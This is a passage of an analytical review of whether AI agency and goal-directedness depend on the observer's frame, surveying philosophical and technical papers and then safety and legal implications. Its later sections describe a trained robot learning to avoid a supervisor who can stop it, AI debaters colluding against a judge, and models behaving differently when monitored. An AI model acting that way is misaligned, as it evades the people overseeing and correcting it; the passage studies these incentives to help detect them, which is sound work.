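| Mouse and cheese | List of actions | A score of 0 became 0.059 | Whether the actions have different effects | Both ways, given the share of actions that lead to the cheese |
| Actor-critic learner | Level of description | Two agents became one | The coarse model must predict the results of interventions | From the detailed model to the coarse one |
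| Language model in a grid | Map used to judge its moves | Optimal moves fell from 97.3% to 90.1% on small grids | Whether the model uses the decoded map | Only with the moves and both maps |

In most of these cases an observer can choose badly. For example, someone who leaves goal-switching off the list predicts the triangle's moves worse than someone who includes it. The observer's choice is least constrained in the cases of the universal prior and the mouse, where two observers can expect exactly the same behaviour forever and still reach different verdicts about agency.

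### The four-condition argument

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on the frame whichever test an observer uses. They start from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors proposed in 2009, which they divide into four conditions. For each one, the observer has to settle something before checking whether a system meets it:

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity.
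- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, and a wall falling to a wrecking ball doesn't. The answer can depend on which causal variables the observer includes, as it did for the thermometer.
- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle for dismissing trivial goals.
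- An agent adapts. Suppose a policy assigns one action to each input. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame.

Abel and colleagues' claims about the separate conditions for agency don't imply that every system is an agent in one frame and not in another. They claim that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries and that nearly all systems can gain or lose a meaningful goal. But they claim only that "there exist cases" in which the source of action changes, and that "many" systems can gain or lose adaptivity.

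A pebble on a lifeless planet is a likely counterexample. Nobody put it where it is, so it would be in the same place even if its position had different consequences. Whichever ordinary physical variables an observer chose, Kenton and colleagues' intervention test would find nothing that adapts for the sake of its effects. The pebble therefore fails the second condition, however loosely an observer reads the others.

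Even if a system can pass or fail each condition depending on the frame, there may be no frame in which it passes all of them. Suppose a hammer has a goal but doesn't adapt in one frame, and adapts but has no goal in another. It isn't an agent in either frame. It would be an agent in a frame that gave it both, but an observer can't always combine parts of different frames. For example, dropping a variable to make the hammer look adaptive may also remove the only variable that could have been its goal.

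Abel and colleagues' main claim is that any measurement of agency needs a frame. This can be true even if some verdicts are the same in every frame. Measuring the speed of light, for example, requires a frame of reference, yet all observers who aren't accelerating get the same answer.

They also call the choice of reference point for goals arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish this. A reward of zero fits any behaviour, which shows only that fitting the behaviour isn't enough to identify a goal. An observer can still compare how well different goals predict new behaviour, or change the surroundings and see which goal the system continues to pursue.

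### Does a score measure the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of the measures themselves. They argue that a goal-directedness score shows how well a formal model fits a system, so it describes a relation between the two instead of a property of the system. If several different goals can each successfully predict a system's behaviour, someone who justifies goals by their predictive success cannot claim to have measured the system's real goal.

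They illustrate the dependence on models by adding a second mouse to the grid. Both mice can smell the cheese, and they move at the same time. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. A mouse that models its rival as part of a fixed environment can't tell which. If its model also includes the rival's reasoning about it, the model soon becomes too large to compute.

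This example shows that a score can be wrong or impractical to calculate, but not that there is nothing to measure. An experimenter could test for a bluff by letting the mouse run alone. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that a model's failure to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

Their broader point that the score describes a relation seems right, but relations can be objective too. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both, and a locksmith can still be wrong about it. The measures can also show a poor fit, as MEG did for the coin-flipping mouse on the two-action list.

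A score can't justify the unqualified statement that a system is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers make the assumptions prominent and apply the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already define their score relative to a goal and a set of variables, so the two sides disagree less than the title *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests.

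### Interpretations that can be wrong

Other researchers accept that treating a system as an agent is optional, and study what it means to treat it *as if* it were one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with beliefs. An interpretation assigns a belief about the outside world to each internal state of a machine, and includes a model of how the world produces the machine's inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule would give.

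One of their examples is a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer could interpret it as working out whether the coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time, starting from even odds. Each head should double the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail should halve them, so when the stored number is d, the odds should be 2^d to 1. The machine stores exactly what this calculation needs, so the interpretation is consistent.

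If the two possibilities are three quarters and one quarter, the odds are 3^d to 1, and that interpretation is also consistent. When the counter is at 3, the machine's confidence is 8 to 1 under the first interpretation and 27 to 1 under the second, and nothing in how the machine works favours either interpretation.

But the observer can't attribute just any belief to the machine. Suppose the observer says the machine also considers a fair coin, and initially treats all three chances of heads (two thirds, one third and one half) as equally likely. After one head and one tail the counter is back at 0, so the machine must have the belief it started with. Bayes' rule, however, raises the probability of a fair coin from 33% to 36%, because a fair coin is the most likely to give one of each. This interpretation is therefore inconsistent, whoever the observer is.

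Virgo and colleagues conclude that a given interpretation is either consistent or not, even if several are consistent. They leave open whether wider evidence, such as the intentions of the machine's designer or the effects of natural selection, could be used to choose between them.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which somebody must act without seeing the full state of the world. A system can count as solving one if its beliefs update consistently and its actions are the best given those beliefs and the goal. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the system and the problem together an agent, so the definition explicitly includes part of the frame.

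Under this definition, the beliefs don't have to be true, and how the system came to exist doesn't matter. The trained program that fails the intervention test because it keeps aiming right can count as an agent here, because it can be interpreted as still believing the cheese is on the right. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing a world, although that world exists only in the interpretation.

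Every system has at least a trivial interpretation, so consistency alone excludes too little. Requiring exact consistency also excludes too much. Virgo and colleagues show that, at least for machines with finitely many states, a non-trivial interpretation requires some changes of state to be impossible. If each input to a finite counter had a tiny chance of moving it from any reading to any other, the counter would have no non-trivial beliefs, however reliably it counted. Real hardware is never perfectly reliable, so to attribute beliefs to it, an observer has to leave the rarest faults out of the description. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar theory could cover approximate reasoning, which might remove this problem. For now, whether an interpretation is consistent is a definite fact about a description of the machine, and the observer chooses how detailed that description is.

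### A necessary condition in the system itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so not objective. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a second train, and both speeds are objective.

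Their alternative deserves attention anyway, because a condition that needed no frame would be a real discovery. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

- A Class I system has no memory. Its output follows its current input, apart from noise and changes in strength that don't depend on the input.
- A Class II system can remember past inputs and transform information irreversibly, but the rule it follows stays the same.
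- A Class III system's rule changes in response to the system's own earlier activity.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Leaving out noise, the simplest Class III system works as follows:

output at step t = T_t(input at step t), and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, output at step t).

Here T_t is the current rule and G is the fixed procedure for updating it. Because G never changes, an observer can treat T_t as part of the system's memory and describe the system with one permanent rule: apply T_t to the input, then update T_t using G. Described this way, the same system belongs to Class II.

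Kagan and colleagues' main example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past voltages across it. They put an ideal memristor in Class II because its equations stay the same even though its resistance changes. They then add two slowly changing quantities, which adjust the strength and the baseline of the input, and put the result in Class III. But the equations for these two quantities also stay the same. An observer can put the devices in different classes only by counting the resistance as memory and the two new quantities as part of the rule.

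A defender could say that slow changes belong to the rule and fast ones to memory. This is a sensible convention, but an observer still has to decide how slow a change must be to count as part of the rule. The same choice arose for language models and their context. Abel and colleagues also describe it under adaptivity, so the proposed alternative to frames still depends on a frame.

Kagan and colleagues list "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same method of control. In their simulation of a Class I thermostat, a timer flips the switch regardless of the input. A thermostat that responds to temperature applies a threshold, so knowing that the heater is on doesn't reveal the exact temperature. By their own definition, this loss of information makes such a thermostat at least a Class II system.

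They also warn that an experimenter who averages over too long a period can miss adaptation. They used four-second windows for an input that sped up from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles a second. This problem is less serious, because an experimenter can detect the mistake by trying shorter windows, whereas no measurement could show whether a changing quantity is memory or part of the rule.

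Part of the hierarchy can still be tested objectively once observers agree on a system's inputs and outputs. They can give the system the same input after different histories and see whether it responds differently. This shows whether the system has memory, without separating memory from the rule. But memory is a much weaker condition than the one Kagan and colleagues want, since a light switch that toggles at each press also has it.

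*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection to outside observers. If a system needs an external agent to draw its boundary, that agent seems to need another to draw its own, and so on without end. But drawing a boundary doesn't make something an agent, just as a birdwatcher who decides to study a bird without its nest doesn't cause the bird to fly. The regress threatens only the view that nothing is an agent until an agent describes it, which is a much stronger claim than frame-dependence.

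### More than one real pattern

Dennett's *Real Patterns* offers a middle view, in which observers choose among patterns without inventing them. He gives the example of sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer bits. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

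A real pattern can contain a lot of noise. If a random quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 730 bits to record the exceptions, so describing the bars still saves space. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

The same criterion applies to the triangle. A fair four-sided die replaces the full list because it makes every sequence of moves equally likely. Amounts of information are in nats.

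| Run | Die | Device | Agent | Hypotheses that beat the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 moves | 34.66 | 18.08 | 37.48 | Device |
| Slow route to the blue balloon (66 moves) | 91.50 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Both |
| Random moves | Under 139 | 141.64 | 144.11 | Neither |

This improves on the original test in two ways: it can return "neither", as it does for random moves, and it doesn't depend on the prior odds of "agent" against "device". An observer who is almost certain that the triangle is a device would still find that the agent hypothesis compresses the slow run by about 19 nats.

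The slow run contains both patterns, so "it is a device" and "it is an agent" need not conflict. Dennett borrows a comparison from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird hunts insects one at a time, while an anteater treats a patch of ants as a single mass of food. Both animals are responding to something real. For Dennett, the observer chooses between real patterns and may prefer a simple description with many errors or a complicated one with few.

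He uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to one simple rule, to show that a pattern can be real even when nothing about the underlying mechanism is hidden. In principle, someone could build a computer in this grid and have it play chess. Anyone patient enough could predict every square from the rule. But an observer who recognised the chess game could predict what would happen many steps later by working out the best move, and would know something useful that the square-by-square calculation doesn't make obvious.

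A critic can reply that the length of a description depends on the language. An observer could invent a language in which "F" stands for one picture of pure noise, which would then seem to contain a pattern. Dennett answers that a language must be able to describe every possible picture, and that names for all of them would need 900 bits. This answer isn't quite enough, since the observer could give one picture a short name and lengthen all the other descriptions by one bit.

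A counting argument helps more. There are so few short descriptions that any language can save more than 20 bits on fewer than one picture in a million. A language chosen before anyone has seen the picture is therefore very unlikely to make pure noise look like a pattern. To do that reliably, someone has to choose the language after seeing the picture, like the observer who sees a lectern standing still and decides that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett objects to astrology on the same grounds, since people have got rich by selling its patterns but not by betting on them.

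Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion to make Dennett's account more firmly realist. If a system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to interpret the system as having it. This would exclude the most elaborate translations, but not all perverse ones. The translation that made a reward-seeking learner appear to avoid reward took only a couple of sentences to state. Forcing the learner to press the other lever exposed the mistake, so a good interpretation should also hold under interventions.

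### What physics has that agency lacks

The word "frame" suggests a comparison with physics, where observers whose measurements differ can convert between them and find quantities on which they agree. Suppose one observer measures 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds (the distance light travels in 3 seconds) between two flashes. A second observer, moving from the first flash towards the second at 60% of the speed of light, measures 4 seconds and zero distance, because both flashes happen right beside that observer. A formula converts either pair of numbers into the other. The time squared minus the distance squared is also 16 for both observers (25 − 9 and 16 − 0).

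Abel and colleagues admit they have no rigorous definition of a frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one, though they suspect the mathematical ingredients already exist. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, comes closer to a formal definition. He specifies which outcomes count as outside the system, which details the observer ignores, how far ahead to look, and what policy maintains the system. He then calculates the system's empowerment, which is how much information its available actions can carry about later outcomes.

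One of his examples shows that a frame can be mistaken. A fixed schedule determines which of two outcomes will occur. If the observer treats the schedule as the system's choice, the system appears to have 1 bit of control, but the figure is 0 if the observer correctly treats the schedule as something the system can't change. Someone who knows how the schedule works can tell which model is right.

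Tsiokos doesn't claim to have shown anything about goals, so his definition leaves out the part of the frame that caused the most disagreement in the six cases. He also keeps the observer's choices fixed when he compares systems in his experiments. Nobody yet appears to have published general rules for converting verdicts between frames.

The cases supply some rules of this kind. The rule for changing the prior odds is the closest match to physics. It works in both directions, and all observers who accept the two hypotheses agree on how much more probable the triangle's direct run is under one than the other. The mouse's scores also convert in both directions, and everyone agrees on how often it gets the cheese.

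Changing a model's variables or level is less like changing frames in physics, because the smaller model discards information. It is more like calculating temperature from the motions of molecules. Temperature is still objective, even though physicists can't recover the motions from it. Similarly, an engineer with the two-agent model of the actor-critic learner can derive the one-agent model and determine which experiments' results it will predict correctly.

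Changing frames in physics isn't always as simple as in the example of the flashes. *(Quantum) reference frames, relational observables, gauge reduction and physical interpretation* (2026) considers frames built from physical fields and defines a change of frame as a canonical transformation, which is a change of variables that preserves the form of the equations of motion. There are at least two obvious candidates for this transformation, and the energy functions that drive the motion in the two frames generally don't match. The lack of a single conversion rule for agency therefore doesn't prove that there is nothing objective to convert.

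The frames most often agree on how behaviour will change when its consequences change. The thermometer models agree on this with or without the blueprint, and the models of the actor-critic learner agree on it with one agent or two. This responsiveness is a fact about the whole arrangement of system, designer and training process, whichever part an observer calls the agent. An observer who says nothing in the arrangement is an agent still has to explain this responsiveness.

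Attributions of goals are less secure. In classical theories of rational choice, a person's preferences determine their utilities up to simple transformations, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. McGregor and colleagues find nothing comparable when an observer has to infer both beliefs and goals from behaviour. Many combinations of beliefs and goals, which can be "of very different character", can make the same behaviour uniquely optimal. Two observers could therefore agree that a system is an agent, and agree on everything it will do, but have no way to convert one account of its goals into the other.

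## What safety arguments need from an agency verdict

Two people who disagree about a machine's goals may still agree on everything it will do, and that agreement is enough for much safety work. Safety researchers use agency verdicts to predict how a system will behave in new conditions, to find out what it has reason to influence, and to notice when several systems act as one. An experimenter can check all these claims once somebody has stated the frame. Courts and regulators also use ideas of agency and autonomy to decide who is responsible for harm, but experiments do much less to settle that question.

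### A robot that avoids its supervisor

Kenton and colleagues discuss a set-up, taken from work by Langlois and Everitt, in which a human can override a learning system's actions. A system that ignores the rule for overriding will generally do worse than one that accounts for it, so training tends to make the policy depend on that rule.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a short corridor and 7 for taking a long one. A supervisor in the short corridor sometimes stops the robot, and a stopped run earns nothing. If the supervisor stops 10% of runs, the short corridor earns 9 points on average and the robot learns to use it. If the supervisor stops more than 30%, the average falls below 7 and the robot learns to take the long corridor, where nobody can stop it.

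One observer says the finished robot is not an agent, because its policy is frozen. Another counts the training as part of the system and says it is an agent. The table shows what both expect if the supervisor stopped half of the robot's training runs.

| Change | Route without retraining | Route after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor stops only one run in ten | Long | Short |
| Stopped runs earn the full 10 points | Long | Short |
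| The supervisor moves to the long corridor | Long | Short |

The observers agree on every entry in the table, so their disagreement about the label can harm only someone who has the label without the table. A building manager who hears that the robot is "not an agent" may conclude that it can't have learned to avoid the supervisor. A manager who hears that it is "an agent" may expect it to return to the short corridor as soon as the supervisor relaxes, which it won't do without retraining.

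The same goes for control incentives. A model that includes the training shows that the robot gains by influencing whether the supervisor stops it, while a model of the finished program alone doesn't. Neither model is wrong, but a safety report that gave only the result from the finished program would mislead readers. Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in the graph of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, which left out how the user model was trained.

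### Groups that act together

A verdict on each part of a system doesn't carry over to the whole. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that developers underestimate risks by testing models one at a time, because simple agents that interact with people, tools and one another may together adapt in ways that none does alone. They adapt Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency to allow for degrees, with separate ratings for how a system chooses actions, represents their outcomes and adapts.

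Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their account of collective agency to debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The debaters must remain opponents, because if they collude, neither will expose the other's errors. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like their Proposition 16, which rules out a collective agent when the rules behind its parts never change, could help show that debaters aren't colluding.

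That assurance would be weaker than it sounds. Two debaters could learn to collude during training and then have their weights frozen. If we treat everything they read as input, their rules no longer respond to anything, so the proposition applies and the pair is not a non-trivial agent, but they would still collude. An overseer would learn more by planting an error in one debater's argument and seeing whether the other points it out.

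The list of candidate goals matters here too. If exactly one debater wins each time, the two can't both raise their scores by cooperating. An observer who considers only the goal of winning will find no reason for them to collude, and to find one must consider other goals they might share, such as shorter debates. Jørgensen and colleagues add that their models describe settled outcomes, whereas systems that keep learning from each other may cycle without settling.

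The overseer needs to try the frame in which the group is one agent and check what it predicts. None of this requires a verdict that holds in every frame.

### Who answers for the harm

Responsibility is different, because people can gain from choosing one label over the other. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also argue that agency makes no sense without accountability. They examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s and found that only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. They warn that companies have a motive to persuade the public that their products are agents, because blame can then pass from the company to the product. They call this "agency washing".

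Air Canada has already tried something similar, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability. In 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger $812.02.

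A company may also prefer the opposite verdict. If a regulation required extra tests for "agents", the delivery robot's maker could point to the robot's frozen policy and say that it isn't one. If the robot later injured somebody, the maker could say that it had acted on its own. Each statement is defensible in some frame, which is the best reason to think that frame-dependence does real damage. A rule that applies to "agents" without fixing the frame lets whoever has the most to gain choose the frame.

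Timaite and Castelle go too far when they deny that agency is also something researchers can measure. The robot will take the long corridor whatever status people give it. But they are right that no measurement of the robot shows who should pay. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic and argues that intervention-based tests of goals help to clarify who should be responsible. Such tests could show that the maker would have prevented an accident by retraining the robot, but they might equally show that the supervisor would have prevented it by standing somewhere else. A court would then have to decide how to divide the blame.

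Counting agents doesn't help with that decision either. The interventional test counts a human and a robot that share a utility as one agent, so a court can't use the count to decide which of them to fine.

### How current laws fix the frame

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). Courts can therefore reject this common defence without deciding whether the system was an agent. The Vermont Legislature's *H.855* (2026) would bar the same defence in that state.

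The law still has to define AI, and its definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". An observer can find an implicit objective for almost anything, so that phrase excludes very little. Most of the systems that the definition excludes are excluded because they don't infer.

Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude evidence about an AI system that bears on causation or foreseeability. The enacted section expressly allows such evidence, along with evidence that somebody else was at fault. A system's behavior therefore still matters in court, but as evidence of what the defendant could have foreseen. A maker who had tested the robot with a strict supervisor would find it hard to argue that its detour was unforeseeable.

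New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places duties on the developers of the largest models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. Applying that test would have required defining "autonomously". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the Governor signed an amended version in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits that wording.

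The amended Act draws its boundary by computing power. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It describes dangerous behaviour mostly from the outside. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one of three ways:

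- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from any of these risks, within 72 hours.

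This is much harder to evade than a rule about "agents", because a developer can't escape it by calling the model a tool. But somebody still has to decide what intention to give the imaginary human, since murder differs from an accident partly in what the killer intended. The boundary also leaves out a group of models that acts as one agent if each model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

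An older American rule on electronic contracts defines an "electronic agent" without referring to goals. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that the term covers a system that acts "without review or action by an individual at the time", so a simple ordering script could qualify. An electronic agent's actions bind a person only if they are "legally attributable" to that person, and the statute leaves that decision to the courts.

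### A rule against choosing the convenient frame

A regulator who wants to know about incentives could remove the advantage of choosing a frame. One possible rule is to treat a control incentive as present if any valid description of the system shows it. A description is valid if it correctly predicts the results of interventions.

The rule works well for the robot. The robot's maker can describe it without an agent, but the description that includes training shows an incentive to avoid being stopped, so the regulator treats the incentive as present. Under the same rule, the regulator also recognizes the actor-critic learner's incentive to influence its reward, which appears only when an observer describes the learner as one agent.

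Without a bar on trivial goals, however, the rule is useless. The usual example of a trivial goal, valuing all outcomes equally, creates no incentives because nothing can change the agent's expected utility. A slightly richer goal does create them. Suppose an observer says that the rock in the pipe gets 10 points for staying where it is and 1 more if no water gets through. Staying put is then always the rock's best choice, so the description never makes a false prediction. But the rock would lose a point if the water flowed as it would have if the rock had rolled away, so the description gives it a control incentive on the water.

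The same trick works for any fixed device. The observer can reward it heavily for doing what it does anyway and lightly for any one of its effects, so the rule flags every device for everything it affects.

Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent's policy to differ between at least two situations. This excludes the rock, but it isn't quite enough, because the difference can be unrelated to the incentive. Suppose an irrigation gate always stays shut by day, but its night-time setting depends on the climate. The observer can use the trick on its daytime behaviour and say that it doesn't care what happens at night. The gate then counts as a non-trivial agent with an invented incentive to stop the water by day.

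A stricter version would require the policy to change when an experimenter changes how the system's actions affect the variable in question. The rock and the gate by day fail this test. The robot passes because its route after retraining depends on how often the supervisor stops it. If stopped runs earn full points, the robot takes the short corridor however often the supervisor intervenes, which confirms that its route depends on the points it loses by being stopped.

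Even this version would flag a hammer together with its makers. That is harmless if regulators apply the rule only to variables they worry about, such as whether people can stop a system. More seriously, failing to find an incentive proves little. A maker who never retrains the robot with a different supervisor will never discover that the robot's route depends on the supervisor, so regulators would have to specify which experiments a developer must run.

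### Watching behaviour in simulation

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer not to attribute goals to AI systems. They propose placing the systems in realistic simulations with other agents and recording how they behave, such as whether they persist when something blocks them or whether they respect social norms. This avoids disputes about exactly what a system wants, like whether a mouse wants cheese in general or only this cheese.

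Testing a robot in simulation still depends partly on the observer's frame, because somebody has to decide what to include in the simulation and which outcomes count as harm. If the simulated building has no supervisor, the test can't reveal that the robot has learned to avoid one.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the results matter only if the simulation resembles real use, a problem the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty. They consider it serious for studies that look for unexpected goals in language models' written reasoning, because the annotators only imagine the harm that might follow. They also accept that people will use AI systems differently in future, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay realistic.

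Some systems may also behave differently when they are watched, as Anthropic's model Claude did during training or monitoring in experiments that Miehling and colleagues cite. A simulation that a model can recognise may therefore show only how the model behaves when monitored. Conversely, under New York's law, a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to make it do so has not caused a reportable incident.

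Rare behaviour is also hard to find by testing. If a system does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, then 1,000 simulated runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. A guess about the system's goal can greatly shorten the search. Someone who suspects the robot is avoiding its supervisor, for example, can retrain it with the supervisor in the other corridor and watch which way it goes.
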